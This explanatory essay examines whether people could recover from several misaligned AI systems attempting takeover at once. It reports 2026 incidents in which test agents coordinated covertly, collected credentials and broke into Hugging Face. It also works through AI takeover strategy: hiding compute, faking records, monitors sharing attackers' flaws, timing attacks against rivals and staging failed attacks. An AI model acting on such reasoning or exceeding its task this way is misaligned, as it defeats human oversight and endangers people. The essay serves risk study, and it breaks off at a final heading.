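# Can humanity recover from simultaneous takeover attempts by several misaligned AI systems?

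## What counts as a simultaneous takeover attempt and as recovery

A simultaneous takeover attempt is an event in which several artificial intelligence (AI) systems try, at about the same time, to take lasting power over people or over what people depend on, such as electricity, money and communications. AI safety researchers treat it as one form of a wider danger they call loss of control. The question here is whether people could then stop the systems, regain control of their institutions and restore essential services. No such event has happened. The evidence comes from theory, scenarios, laboratory tests, research on other disasters and, since the summer of 2026, a few incidents in which AI systems under test broke into real companies' computers.

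### Misaligned systems and why they might seek power

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Goal" here means a steady direction in what the system does, whether or not it has feelings or awareness.

Misalignment can arise from the ordinary way AI models are trained. Developers adjust a huge set of numbers until the model's outputs score well on some measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the measure can be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback from human graders made systems better at convincing the graders that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the model can draw the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin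 that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The coin example does not look like a bid for power. The usual argument that an AI system would make one is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Christiano (2023) tied this argument to training in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to fellow researchers. If developers reward a system for measured results and penalize it when they catch it cheating, it may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will catch it. The most thorough way for the second kind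 of system to cheat is to remove people's power to correct the score. Christiano did not claim to know which of the two a system would learn, and he put the odds of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control, including strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The systems reviewed date from mid-2025 or earlier, but a less artificial case occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the company's AI agents stopped working on their own test assignments and began to gather passwords, access and information that might be useful to a larger group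 of agents. This is roughly the behaviour that the thesis predicts, but it happened in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, a setting that came close to encouraging break-ins.

Having a wrong goal does not by itself count as a takeover attempt, and safeguards can hold a misaligned system in check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the chance to do so.

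### One model, many copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of the model at once, and each copy can work on its own task. An agent is a copy that plans and takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, all copies of a small number of models, and meant each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

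For recovery, it is most useful to count takeover attempts by what responders must find and stop separately. Two groups of AI copies that must be stopped separately are two attempts, even if both run on the same weights. Counting models is unreliable because copies of two different models have taken part in the same attack, and counting copies would make a single attack by 700 copies count as 700 attempts. Attempts are simultaneous when they overlap, so that responders face the second before they have dealt with the first. They need not begin on the same day, and the systems need not know of each other.

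### Three ways in which attempts can coincide

In the most familiar picture, systems exchange messages to agree on a plan, divide the work and decide when to move. The agents in the July incident did this on a small scale. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and when another asked the group to hold back while it prepared its next step, agents waited. They were looking for a way to fool their test's automated scorer, so this was joint planning but not a takeover attempt. Such a plan needs a communication channel, which defenders may find and cut.

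Takeover attempts can also coincide without any contact between the systems, because they share a flaw or respond to the same trigger. In the spring of 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, and for weeks it looked as if four developers had each lost control of a model. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all the breaches went back to one testing firm, Irregular. According to OpenAI, the firm's test environment had a live internet connection, although the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also attributes the disclosures to "the same underlying issue". The flaw was in the test rather than the models' goals, so the case shows only how one fault can cause several break-ins that look unrelated.

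For several AI systems to attempt takeover at once without coordinating, they would need a shared fault in their goals, for instance because several companies trained their models by the same method, and an opportunity to act. Christiano argues that such systems would all behave well while takeover is impossible, since people would correct any that tried, and that takeover would then become possible for all of them at the same time. The trigger could be a war that ties down the people who monitor the systems. Defenders would have no messages to intercept, but someone who understood the flaw in one system would know what to look for in the others.

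Finally, systems can join an attempt that another has begun. By July 11 some agents had found a way into Hugging Face's servers and posted it on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly took part, though the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as outside their task. Christiano compares a larger version of this to a revolt, in which each sign of success makes it safer for others to join. The timing of the response therefore matters a great deal, because the other systems may never start if people stop the first one early.

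Real events will not fit neatly into one of these kinds. The July attack had elements of all of them. A few agents coordinated, hundreds joined, and both had a common cause, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

### What it means to lose control

By the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control has occurred when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer and getting control back would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The definition excludes small failures, such as a system that ignores an instruction until someone switches it off. It also excludes the July incident, because OpenAI was able to stop the test runs and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

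*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control in the field. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines it broadly to cover any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words. The report's newer wording is more useful for thinking about recovery, because "no clear path" could mean either that nobody has found a path yet or that none exists.

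"Extremely costly" means that people could regain control, but only by causing terrible harm. They might have to shut down data centres across several countries, or cut networks and power that hospitals and food supplies depend on. "Impossible" means that nothing people could still do would restore control, however much harm they accepted. Recovery from an attack by the same AI system could be extremely costly or impossible, depending on the system's surroundings. An attack that would be irreversible where software controls every switch may be reversible where engineers can still shut down power stations by hand. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a framework for emergency response on this distinction.

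During a takeover attempt, people might not know whether they could still recover. A government that wrongly believed its position was hopeless would give up, and one that wrongly believed it could still win might cut off a continent's electricity for no benefit.

### Four outcomes

The best outcome is recovery, in which people regain lasting control of their institutions and restore the services they depend on. In the second, people govern themselves again but in a much poorer world, where much of the population, industry or knowledge is gone and may not return for generations. In the third, people survive, but AI systems make the important decisions and people live on whatever those systems leave them, which could mean misery or a fair degree of comfort. The fourth outcome is extinction.

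Gruetzemacher notes that permanently losing control need not mean extinction, though discussions of AI risk often treat the two as the same. Scenarios in which control is impossible to regain range from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity, and all of them last indefinitely.

Survival and recovery are therefore different questions that need different evidence. Survival depends on food, water, medicine and disease, and on whether the systems in charge do things that kill people. Recovery depends on who can give orders to the power stations, the banks and the army and have them carried out. Everyone might live through a takeover that nobody ever reverses, or people might win back control by means that kill a great many of them. For example, Gruetzemacher's measure of last resort, an emergency shutdown of power and production, would probably affect billions of people through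 the loss of medical care, food and water. So a study showing that some human population would almost certainly outlast a given disaster does not show that it would rule itself, and an argument that people could never shut the systems down does not show that everyone would die.

Gruetzemacher would count a recovery as inadequate if it restored services and infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off later choices. For example, the recovery would not be adequate if a general defeated the AI systems but never gave up his emergency powers.

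### The steps of recovery, and what several attackers do to them

Gruetzemacher divides recovery into five steps that resemble the standard procedure for computer security incidents: detection, verification, containment, neutralization and repair of the damage. The last step is called restoration here because "recovery" refers to the whole process.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, while verification means establishing what it is and who or what is behind it. The gap between the two can be wide. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the test did not need to stop. Several attackers can set off more alarms, and a conspicuous attempt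 can draw attention away from a less visible one. Investigators may also misjudge how many attackers there are. They could mistake separate attackers for one and stop investigating after catching the first, or search for a conspiracy when the systems only share a fault.

Containment stops the systems from acting or spreading, mainly by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power they depend on. A single system in one data centre is a local problem, but several systems may depend on different equipment in different countries, and no one government has authority over all of it. If responders cut off one system and leave another running, the second has warning and time to prepare. Cutting off more infrastructure also increases the harm that the response itself causes.

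Neutralization permanently removes the threat, including hidden or dormant copies, and must come before containment is lifted. Otherwise the threat returns when power is restored. OpenAI saw an apparently harmless example of this in early July 2026, when it rebuilt the server where agents had left messages, incidentally erasing their message board, and resumed its tests. By July 8, agents had made a new board. When there are several attackers, each must be neutralized before containment is lifted, so how long the networks stay shut down depends on the attacker that is hardest to find.

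Restoration brings back power, communications, payments, supplies and working government. These depend on one another. Repairing a grid takes communications and fuel, and delivering fuel takes power and payments, so attackers who damage several services at once could block repairs at more than one point. Restoration would be harder still if people had come to rely on AI systems for repairs, because after an attack through a shared flaw they could not be sure that the remaining systems were free of it.

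### Three views

On the first view, a joint attempt by capable AI systems would permanently end human control, because those systems would already be running the infrastructure, monitoring and defences people would need to resist. On the second, misaligned systems would obstruct one another and some would act before they were strong enough to succeed, giving people a chance to recover. On the third, the outcome depends on what governments, companies and communities have prepared beforehand.

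## The case that human control would be lost for good

People have different reasons for thinking that a joint takeover attempt would permanently end human control. Some point to how much of the world's work AI systems will be doing, others to how many copies could run at once, and others to how far a superintelligent system would outclass any human opponent. Someone can reject one of these arguments and still accept another.

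### A world that AI systems run and monitor

In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a future in which AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most new code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most financial trades and would do the fighting in a war. People still act in these fields, but they rely on AI systems to tell them what is going on and advise them. He did not claim to know how far off this is, but noted that if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it does not take very long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions (a thousandfold increase takes about ten years).

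In Christiano's scenario, few people understand the most important work, and often nobody does. Hardly anyone who orders a parcel today could explain what happens inside an Amazon warehouse, but somebody can. Because developers can no longer follow the AI systems' decisions, they judge the systems by their results. Christiano fears that this kind of training could teach a system to cheat where nobody will notice. People also rely on other AI systems to catch bad behaviour, since only those can keep up, and in time they leave ordinary law enforcement and defence to AI as well.

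Having AI systems check one another would work most of the time. If one system tried to seize the data centre it ran in, others would oppose it or alert people, who would correct it. But this would not protect against a failure common to all of them, because the systems that should raise the alarm, cut the network or defend the power station would be on the attacker's side. Christiano thinks that if all the AI systems in such a world wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed, and he does not regard this as the controversial part of his argument. Even in the futures he hopes for, AI systems could take over if they acted together, but they do not want to.

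A society can be badly hurt by a passive failure and still rebuild, but AI systems that want to keep their power would go on working against the rebuilding. The case for permanent loss depends on this difference. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) draws the same contrast with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. A failed power grid does not resist repair either. One listener objected that people already live with this sort of danger, since a grid failure could kill a large part of humanity, and Christiano agreed that this was plausible.

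Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how the world could reach that point without anyone choosing it. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well too, because doing good work gets it more influence. If developers give the most responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system. Christiano calls the efforts to root out such systems "immune systems". These efforts work only while they are more sophisticated than the systems they target, so people will have to automate them as AI improves, and the automated version may also seek influence.

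As long as people could recover from a widespread failure, influence-seeking systems have good reason to stay useful and look harmless. Once society depends on them too heavily to recover, they have more to gain from a strong position after a collapse than from continued cooperation. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because society will first become unable to recover when it is already weakened. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong, the disruption pushes others into conditions they weren't trained for, and frightened people cause more failures. Afterward, people still face powerful systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

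Human control could also end quietly. Military leaders might issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They would then turn to another institution to enforce the order and run into the same problem.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on research into AI risk, Christiano compared the future AI workforce to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated the world's work to them, he argued, there is no other way to get it done, and the workforce is strong enough to stop anyone who tries to take it back. This is the clearest reason to think the loss would be permanent, but it is also the part of the argument most open to challenge, because it assumes that dependence has grown unchecked. *What failure looks like* allows that people might withstand a correlated failure if they made a large and deliberate effort to rely less on fragile machines, though Christiano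 warns that this could be very expensive.

### Numbers instead of genius

Another argument for the same conclusion does not require AI systems to be cleverer than people, or even society to depend on them. An AI model that could do everything a capable person can do working remotely at a computer, but nothing more, would still have the advantage of numbers. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers used to train it could run many copies.

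Suppose that training a model takes $10^{30}$ elementary calculations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ per second. The same amount of computing used for training could then run copies for a total of $10^{30} / 10^{14} = 10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. A company could use it to run 300 million copies for one year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are guesses and could be off by a factor of a hundred or more. The copies could also add to their number by earning money, renting more computers and looking for ways to run on less computing. Companies already routinely run large numbers of copies, as in OpenAI's test of July 2026.

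To keep people from shutting them down, the AI systems would need computers that people couldn't simply unplug. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting buildings and machines, which would belong to those people on paper. They could also stay on a company's own servers and fake the records so that managers thought they were doing their assigned work. From either base, they could buy more machines, recruit more helpers and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack. Investigators searching for hidden machines would rely on AI systems of their own, and the argument assumes that those systems would side with the takeover.

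Keeping AI systems scarce would not remove the danger. If governments allowed only a few copies, most of the world's computers would not be running one, and a single escaped copy could spread to rented or stolen machines with little competition. The argument therefore applies whether AI systems are common or scarce, although if they are scarce it depends much more on one copy staying hidden for a long time.

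The argument is weaker than the number of AI copies makes it seem. Carlsmith points out that AI systems that outperform the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations when those organisations have the best technology and AI systems that still work for them. Some kinds of power also take time to acquire, however many minds are available. New weapons and materials need laboratories and physical experiments, and a hundred million extra AI copies would not shorten an experiment that takes a month. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and large building projects are hard to hide.

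The comparison with human numbers also depends on the premise that all the copies are on one side, which the arithmetic does nothing to support. In the July incident, about 500 of the 1,200 agents that found the message board never joined the attack, although most of those active at the time did.

### No second try against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a contest so uneven that neither numbers nor dependence would matter much. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task. Their central point, set out in the online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After*, is that AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction before some threshold, but after it, one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers can run their tests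 only before the threshold, but the results have to hold after it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a co-worker named Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. To see whether he can be trusted, you first make him the pretend dictator of a town. He behaves well, but you learn little from this, because the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out. As dictator of the country, he would face a different sort of temptation, such as ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Developers could try to fool an AI system into believing that it has a real chance to take over, and then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to build a convincing deception, the developers would need a correct theory of how the system thinks, which they could not check until the system had a real opportunity. By then the system might also have changed a great deal,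 or have built successors that think differently.

Another supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that once a rogue superintelligence is an opponent, "humanity has essentially already lost", and that a system capable of winning would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. It says that weaker AI systems may cause disasters that people survive, but that people probably would not draw the right lesson from them. On this view, several simultaneous attempts by superintelligent systems would be no harder to survive than one, since one would already be fatal.

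Part of this is true by definition. The threshold is the point after which an attack by AI would succeed, so nobody recovers from an attack after it. The definition does not establish whether any real AI system will cross the threshold, or how we would know that one had. A review of the book in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

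In an online discussion titled *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher argues that no single day separates the time before AI systems can take over from the time after. AI systems started with short coding tasks and will move on to work that lasts days and then months, as an intern becomes a manager. If they were misaligned, he would expect to see increasingly large failures along the way. For those failures not to appear, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Others reply that people can fix each failure they see and still miss the one that matters, because the first real test of their monitoring comes when an AI system is able to take over.

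The researcher expects AI models to become deeply integrated into infrastructure, and he agrees that if all of them suddenly acted with malice at the same time, they could do almost any amount of damage, possibly up to extinction. So he accepts Christiano's claim about what a joint attempt could do in a world that depends on AI, but disagrees about whether people would reach that world without having noticed and dealt with the problem.

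### Where the arguments agree and where they part

All three arguments assume that the AI systems' goals conflict with human control, and that the systems mostly behave well until they have a good chance of winning. All three also include a threshold past which people have no means of correction left, but they differ on what creates it. For Christiano it is dependence, above all the loss of any independent way to monitor AI systems. For the argument from numbers it is a large enough supply of computers beyond human reach. For Yudkowsky and Soares it is the gap in intelligence between AI systems and people. A single sufficiently intelligent system would be enough in their argument, whereas the other two need many copies or systems to be on the same side.

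If dependence is the problem, it helps to keep manual controls and staff who know how to use them. If numbers are the problem, governments should know where the large computers are and who is using them. Neither measure would protect anyone from the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so they want governments to prevent it from being built, and they put little hope in plans for the aftermath. If their argument is right, most of the later questions about recovery apply only to weaker systems.

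### Would the systems want it, and would they all fail together?

The assumption about goals is less secure than the arguments make it look. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but he thinks this proves very little about what an AI system would do. He distinguishes this claim from two stronger ones. The first is that such agents would pursue power. The second, which a takeover requires, is that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

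A misaligned system would not necessarily threaten everyone. One that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To threaten everyone, a system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or give something else so much weight that it outweighed everything. Thorstad notes that many standard examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. When he gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

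His distinction between the claims is sound, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak support for his view, because a model can know that something is wrong and still do it. The agents in the July incident recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway. But fooling a test's scorer is very different from wanting to rule the world, so the incident leaves open whether any AI system would pursue power to the extent that the pessimistic view requires.

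The other doubtful assumption is that all the safeguards would fail at once. Developers increasingly combine several methods so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the value of doing this depends on how correlated the failures are. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, so the second and third add no protection.

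The same holds for AI systems that monitor one another. In Christiano's scenario, the monitors are worthless because they share the flaw of the systems they monitor. This is a reasonable fear if every company trains its models by similar methods, but some monitors might not share the flaw. A few that work on different principles, or a few people who can read the instruments themselves, might be enough to raise the alarm. The alarm would be of little use, though, if the failed systems controlled every means of responding.

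### What has changed since 2023

In the same talk, Christiano considered what would happen if every system trained by deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, turned against humanity at once. He thought that with the systems of February 2023 "we'd probably be OK", though he said this was not totally obvious and would depend on how cleverly the systems acted. His guess looks reasonable in hindsight, because AI systems at that time could do little on their own and people could manage without them.

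AI systems can now do much more on their own, as the break-ins of spring and July 2026 showed. Uuk and colleagues' cautious conclusion about loss of control is based on older systems, so it cannot establish how dangerous the systems of late 2026 would be.

A takeover would require more than breaking into a company. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them. The argument from numbers depends on AI systems being able to set themselves up on machines nobody knows about, pay for them and stay there while people search. An agent that can break into a server would also need to move a very large file of weights unnoticed, find suitable hardware and keep it running for months.

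People's dependence on AI systems is harder to judge than the systems' capability. A useful measure is what people lose when they switch the systems off. When OpenAI stopped the July runs, it lost a test and some working time, but no hospital or bank stopped operating as a result. People would lose much more if they switched off every advanced AI system in use, though they ran hospitals, banks and power stations without such systems only a few years ago, and most of the people who did so are still working.

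The share of new code that AI systems write is a poor guide to short-run dependence on them, even though software is one of the fields on Christiano's list. A program that an AI model wrote last year keeps running after the model is switched off, while a factory that needs a model's decisions every minute stops. AI-written code could still hinder recovery, because it could contain flaws that an attacker planted, and if nobody has read it closely, engineers will be slow to repair it without AI help. A company whose models write nearly all its code might therefore operate normally for weeks without them and then be unable to fix its first serious fault.

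On balance, Christiano's answer is much less comfortable in 2026 than it was in 2023. A general revolt of today's AI systems could be a severe emergency, with many break-ins at once and great confusion about which computers to trust. It would probably not end human control for good, because people still staff the data centres and power stations and command the armies. That judgement depends heavily on people's ability to manage without AI systems, and it weakens with every essential job they hand over completely.

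### Carlsmith's estimates

In 2021, Carlsmith divided the argument that a catastrophe will occur by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand power, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
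| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. The first four alone give about 14%, which was in effect Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI systems would do at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power. The fifth premise concerns recovery. Even after damage on that scale, he gave people a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment.

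He had several reasons for leaving so much room. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far short of the end of human control. A disaster of that size would also lead companies to recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans that nobody would consider in calmer times, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he also recognized that AI might improve too fast for people to learn from the disaster, and that caution could put those who exercised it at a competitive disadvantage. He also thought that some misaligned systems might behave well for years after their release and misbehave only once other systems had thrown civilization into disorder.

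That last possibility comes close to a simultaneous attempt, but the 60% is not an estimate for simultaneous attempts. The fourth premise counts the combined damage from all harmful power-seeking, so a long series of separate thefts and break-ins would satisfy it, and people might correct each of those in turn. The chance of correction should be lower if several capable systems attacked at once. People could also avoid permanent disempowerment without recovering. Carlsmith mentions a future in which people cannot remove the AI systems and end up sharing power with them, which he considers dire and perhaps unstable.

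He asked readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his own overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but in the note announcing the change he didn't say how much of the increase came from each premise. If all of it came from the fifth, his 40% for that premise would have to rise to almost 80%, reducing the chance of correction from 60% to little more than 20%. More likely the increase was spread over several premises, in which case his confidence in recovery fell by less, or perhaps not at all.

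## The case that rivalry and early attacks would leave room to recover

Christiano's scenario and the argument from numbers both depend on most AI systems ending up on the same side. But misaligned systems could have goals that conflict with one another's as well as with ours. Each would then have reason to fear the others, and some might attack long before they were strong enough to win. There is also a separate argument that a system unsure of winning would gain more by trading with people than by fighting them.

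### Why a misaligned system might be unable to wait

In many takeover stories, an AI system behaves well while it gathers strength and attacks only when it is almost sure to win. These stories assume that the system loses nothing by waiting.

Suppose, though, that one system's goal is to turn as much of the world as possible into paperclips and another's is to turn it into pencils. People stand in the way of both, but the systems also stand in each other's way, because only one of them can have the whole world. Even a small difference in goals could be enough to cause this conflict, since a world full of blue paperclips is useless to a system whose goal is to make red ones. If such systems become cheap to build, many companies will release them, and each release will add a competitor.

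Developers also regularly replace models with new versions, and in fixing a model's faults they may change what it pursues. The new version then becomes a rival to the old one, with fewer bugs and more training data. An early test version is in the worst position because its developers will almost certainly replace it soon. If its successor won't share its goal, it has to act before then.

### Growing stronger against the arrival of rivals

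A simple model shows the dilemma. Let $P(t)$ be a system's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at time $t$. Let $N(t)$ be the effective number of rivals, counting the system itself, so that $N$ starts at one. A weak rival adds less than one to this number and a strong rival adds more. If the AI systems fight each other once humanity is beaten, the system's chance of final success is

$$S(t) = \frac{P(t)}{N(t)}$$

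Waiting raises both a system's chance of defeating humanity, $P$, and its number of rivals, $N$, so the best time to attack depends on which grows faster. Nobody has measured either, and the figures below are only illustrations. Suppose two systems each start with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. For the fast improver, that chance doubles every year while the number of rivals grows 1.5-fold. For the slow improver, the chance grows 1.5-fold every year while the number of rivals doubles.

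| Years waited | Fast improver: chance of beating humanity | Rivals | Final success | Slow improver: chance of beating humanity | Rivals | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 8 | 0.4% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 15 | 7% | 15% | 100 | 0.15% |
| 8 | 100% | 26 | 4% | 26% | 256 | 0.1% |

The fast improver should wait about 6.6 years, until it is certain to beat humanity, and then attack immediately, because further delay only brings more rivals. Its chance of final success is then about 7%. Rivalry doesn't help people in this case, because they lose before the AI systems turn on each other.

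The slow improver's prospects fall by a quarter every year, so its best move is to attack at once, even with a 1% chance of success. The same would be true if it started at 10% or one in 100,000, because only the growth rates matter. The systems least likely to become powerful therefore have the most reason to attack early.

Rivalry can make even a fast-improving AI system act hastily. The number of rivals doubles about every 1.7 years, so a plan that saves more than 1.7 years is worth choosing even if it halves the system's chance of beating humanity.

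Someone who thinks that taking over the world is very hard, and that the first systems to try will be clumsy, should expect AI systems to improve slowly. Rivals would probably make little difference if, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, a system could become overwhelmingly powerful within months. There may also be few rivals if each system needs a huge, expensive facility, but then people would have fewer places to watch.

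The model's most doubtful assumption is that every system wants everything and places no value on a world in which another system wins. Thorstad's objection applies here too: a system that cares about several things, or would accept a modest share, has much less reason to attack anyone. The model also treats each system as a separate contender. Thousands of copies with the same goal might count as one contender, and the agents in the July incident worked together instead of fighting.

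### What weak early attacks would do for people

People would much rather face an attack with a 1% chance of success than one that the attacker has prepared for years. Most weak attacks would fail, and each failure would give investigators a system to examine and a method to guard against. The attackers would also share some weaknesses, since all of them need computers and electricity. And if many systems were competing in secret, people would probably notice signs of it, such as sabotage at AI companies or one system informing on another, before the decisive attack.

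However, small chances of success add up over many attacks. If 100 systems attack independently and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If people instead learn from every failed attack and cut the next attacker's odds by a tenth, the total chance stays below 10%, however many systems try. Early attacks therefore help mainly if people use them to improve their defences. Whether failed attacks lead to such reform is a question for later.

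In the model, the attacks also come at different times, as each new system appears and makes its choice. But if a company announced a far more capable AI system, every weaker system might conclude that it was running out of time, and many could attack at the same time. These weak attacks could together exhaust the responders, even if no single attack had much chance of success. This would still be easier to survive than a joint attack by systems that had waited until they were ready.

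### Alliances and betrayal

Rivals could also pool what they know. If a group's chance of beating humanity grows faster than the number of outside rivals, the group, like a fast improver, should wait until it is sure of winning. It could destroy any system that refused to join. Such a group would probably be worse for people than one strong system, because its members could correct each other's mistakes.

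The allies' difficulty is that they intend to fight each other afterwards. The table below illustrates this for two systems, A and B. It shows each system's percentage chance of final success, with A's first.

| | B waits | B strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| **A strikes first** | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If both systems wait, they are certain to defeat humanity, and each then has a 50% chance of beating the other. But A does better by striking whatever B does. Striking raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 51% if B waits, and from 10% to 20% if B strikes. The same is true for B, so both strike, and each ends up with a 20% chance when it could have had 50%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. This helps people, because the two systems' combined chance of winning falls to 40%. There is a 60% chance that somebody else wins, which could be people or a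 third AI system.

This result depends on a single percentage point. If striking first were worth less than 50, neither system would gain by betraying a partner that waits, and the alliance could hold. A one-in-forty risk that the strike fails and leaves the striker with 10 would be enough to lower its expected payoff to just below 50. Each system would still need some confidence that the other will wait, since one that expects to be attacked does better by attacking. But when betrayal pays only slightly more than cooperation, people have weak grounds for relying on the alliance to fail.

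Allied AI systems could also try to remove their reason for fighting each other. If one system's goal is to make red paperclips and another's is to make blue ones, they could agree to make purple ones, or to divide the world 70:30 according to their strength. Such agreements are hard for people to enforce because people can lie about their intentions, but AI systems might be able to verify what each will do by inspecting each other's code. Sceptics reply that two superpowers cannot secure world peace by signing a contract, and that each AI system would keep looking for a way to get the other's share. A third system could punish cheating, but it might prefer to destroy both. Experiments described later test whether AI systems do cooperate.

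Unequal growth also strains an alliance, because a system that is falling behind its partner has reason to strike while it still can. If one partner plans to kill everyone and another's goal requires people to be alive, the second has to stop the first. A system that wants people's trust can also earn it by exposing the others.

### Rivals who stop the leader, and attacks staged to slow them

In the model, the AI systems fight each other only after humanity has lost. But the system that defeats humanity might gain weapons or factories that make it unbeatable. The others would then have to stop the leader before it defeated humanity, and might help people in order to do so. They would turn on the next system to pull ahead too, so people could survive for some time by playing the systems off against each other.

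This would work only for measures against one system or a few. Cutting the electricity would threaten all of them, so rivals that had been willing to let the leader be shut down would then have a common reason to resist. People would therefore have to think carefully before using their most powerful measure, because it could lead the systems to ally against them.

A system could also try to slow the arrival of rivals. It might sabotage AI companies or provoke another system into an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people and then fails. Frightened governments would then restrict new AI systems but might keep existing ones that seemed safe.

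Suppose a slow improver does this in its third year. New restrictions reduce the yearly growth in rivals from 2-fold to 1.2-fold, but greater suspicion halves the system's own chance of beating humanity. Its prospects are worse at first, but by about the thirteenth year its chance of final success reaches 2%, twice what it would have had by attacking at the start. If the restrictions come only in the sixth year, there are already so many rivals that its chance of final success is about 0.6%, even if it loses none of its own strength. It would then have done better to attack at the start.

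Early failures are less reassuring if an attack could have been staged. Investigators might catch the visible attacker but miss the system that provoked it. If a government then banned new models but kept trusting the existing ones, it would give that system the time it needed.

### Trade and law instead of revolt

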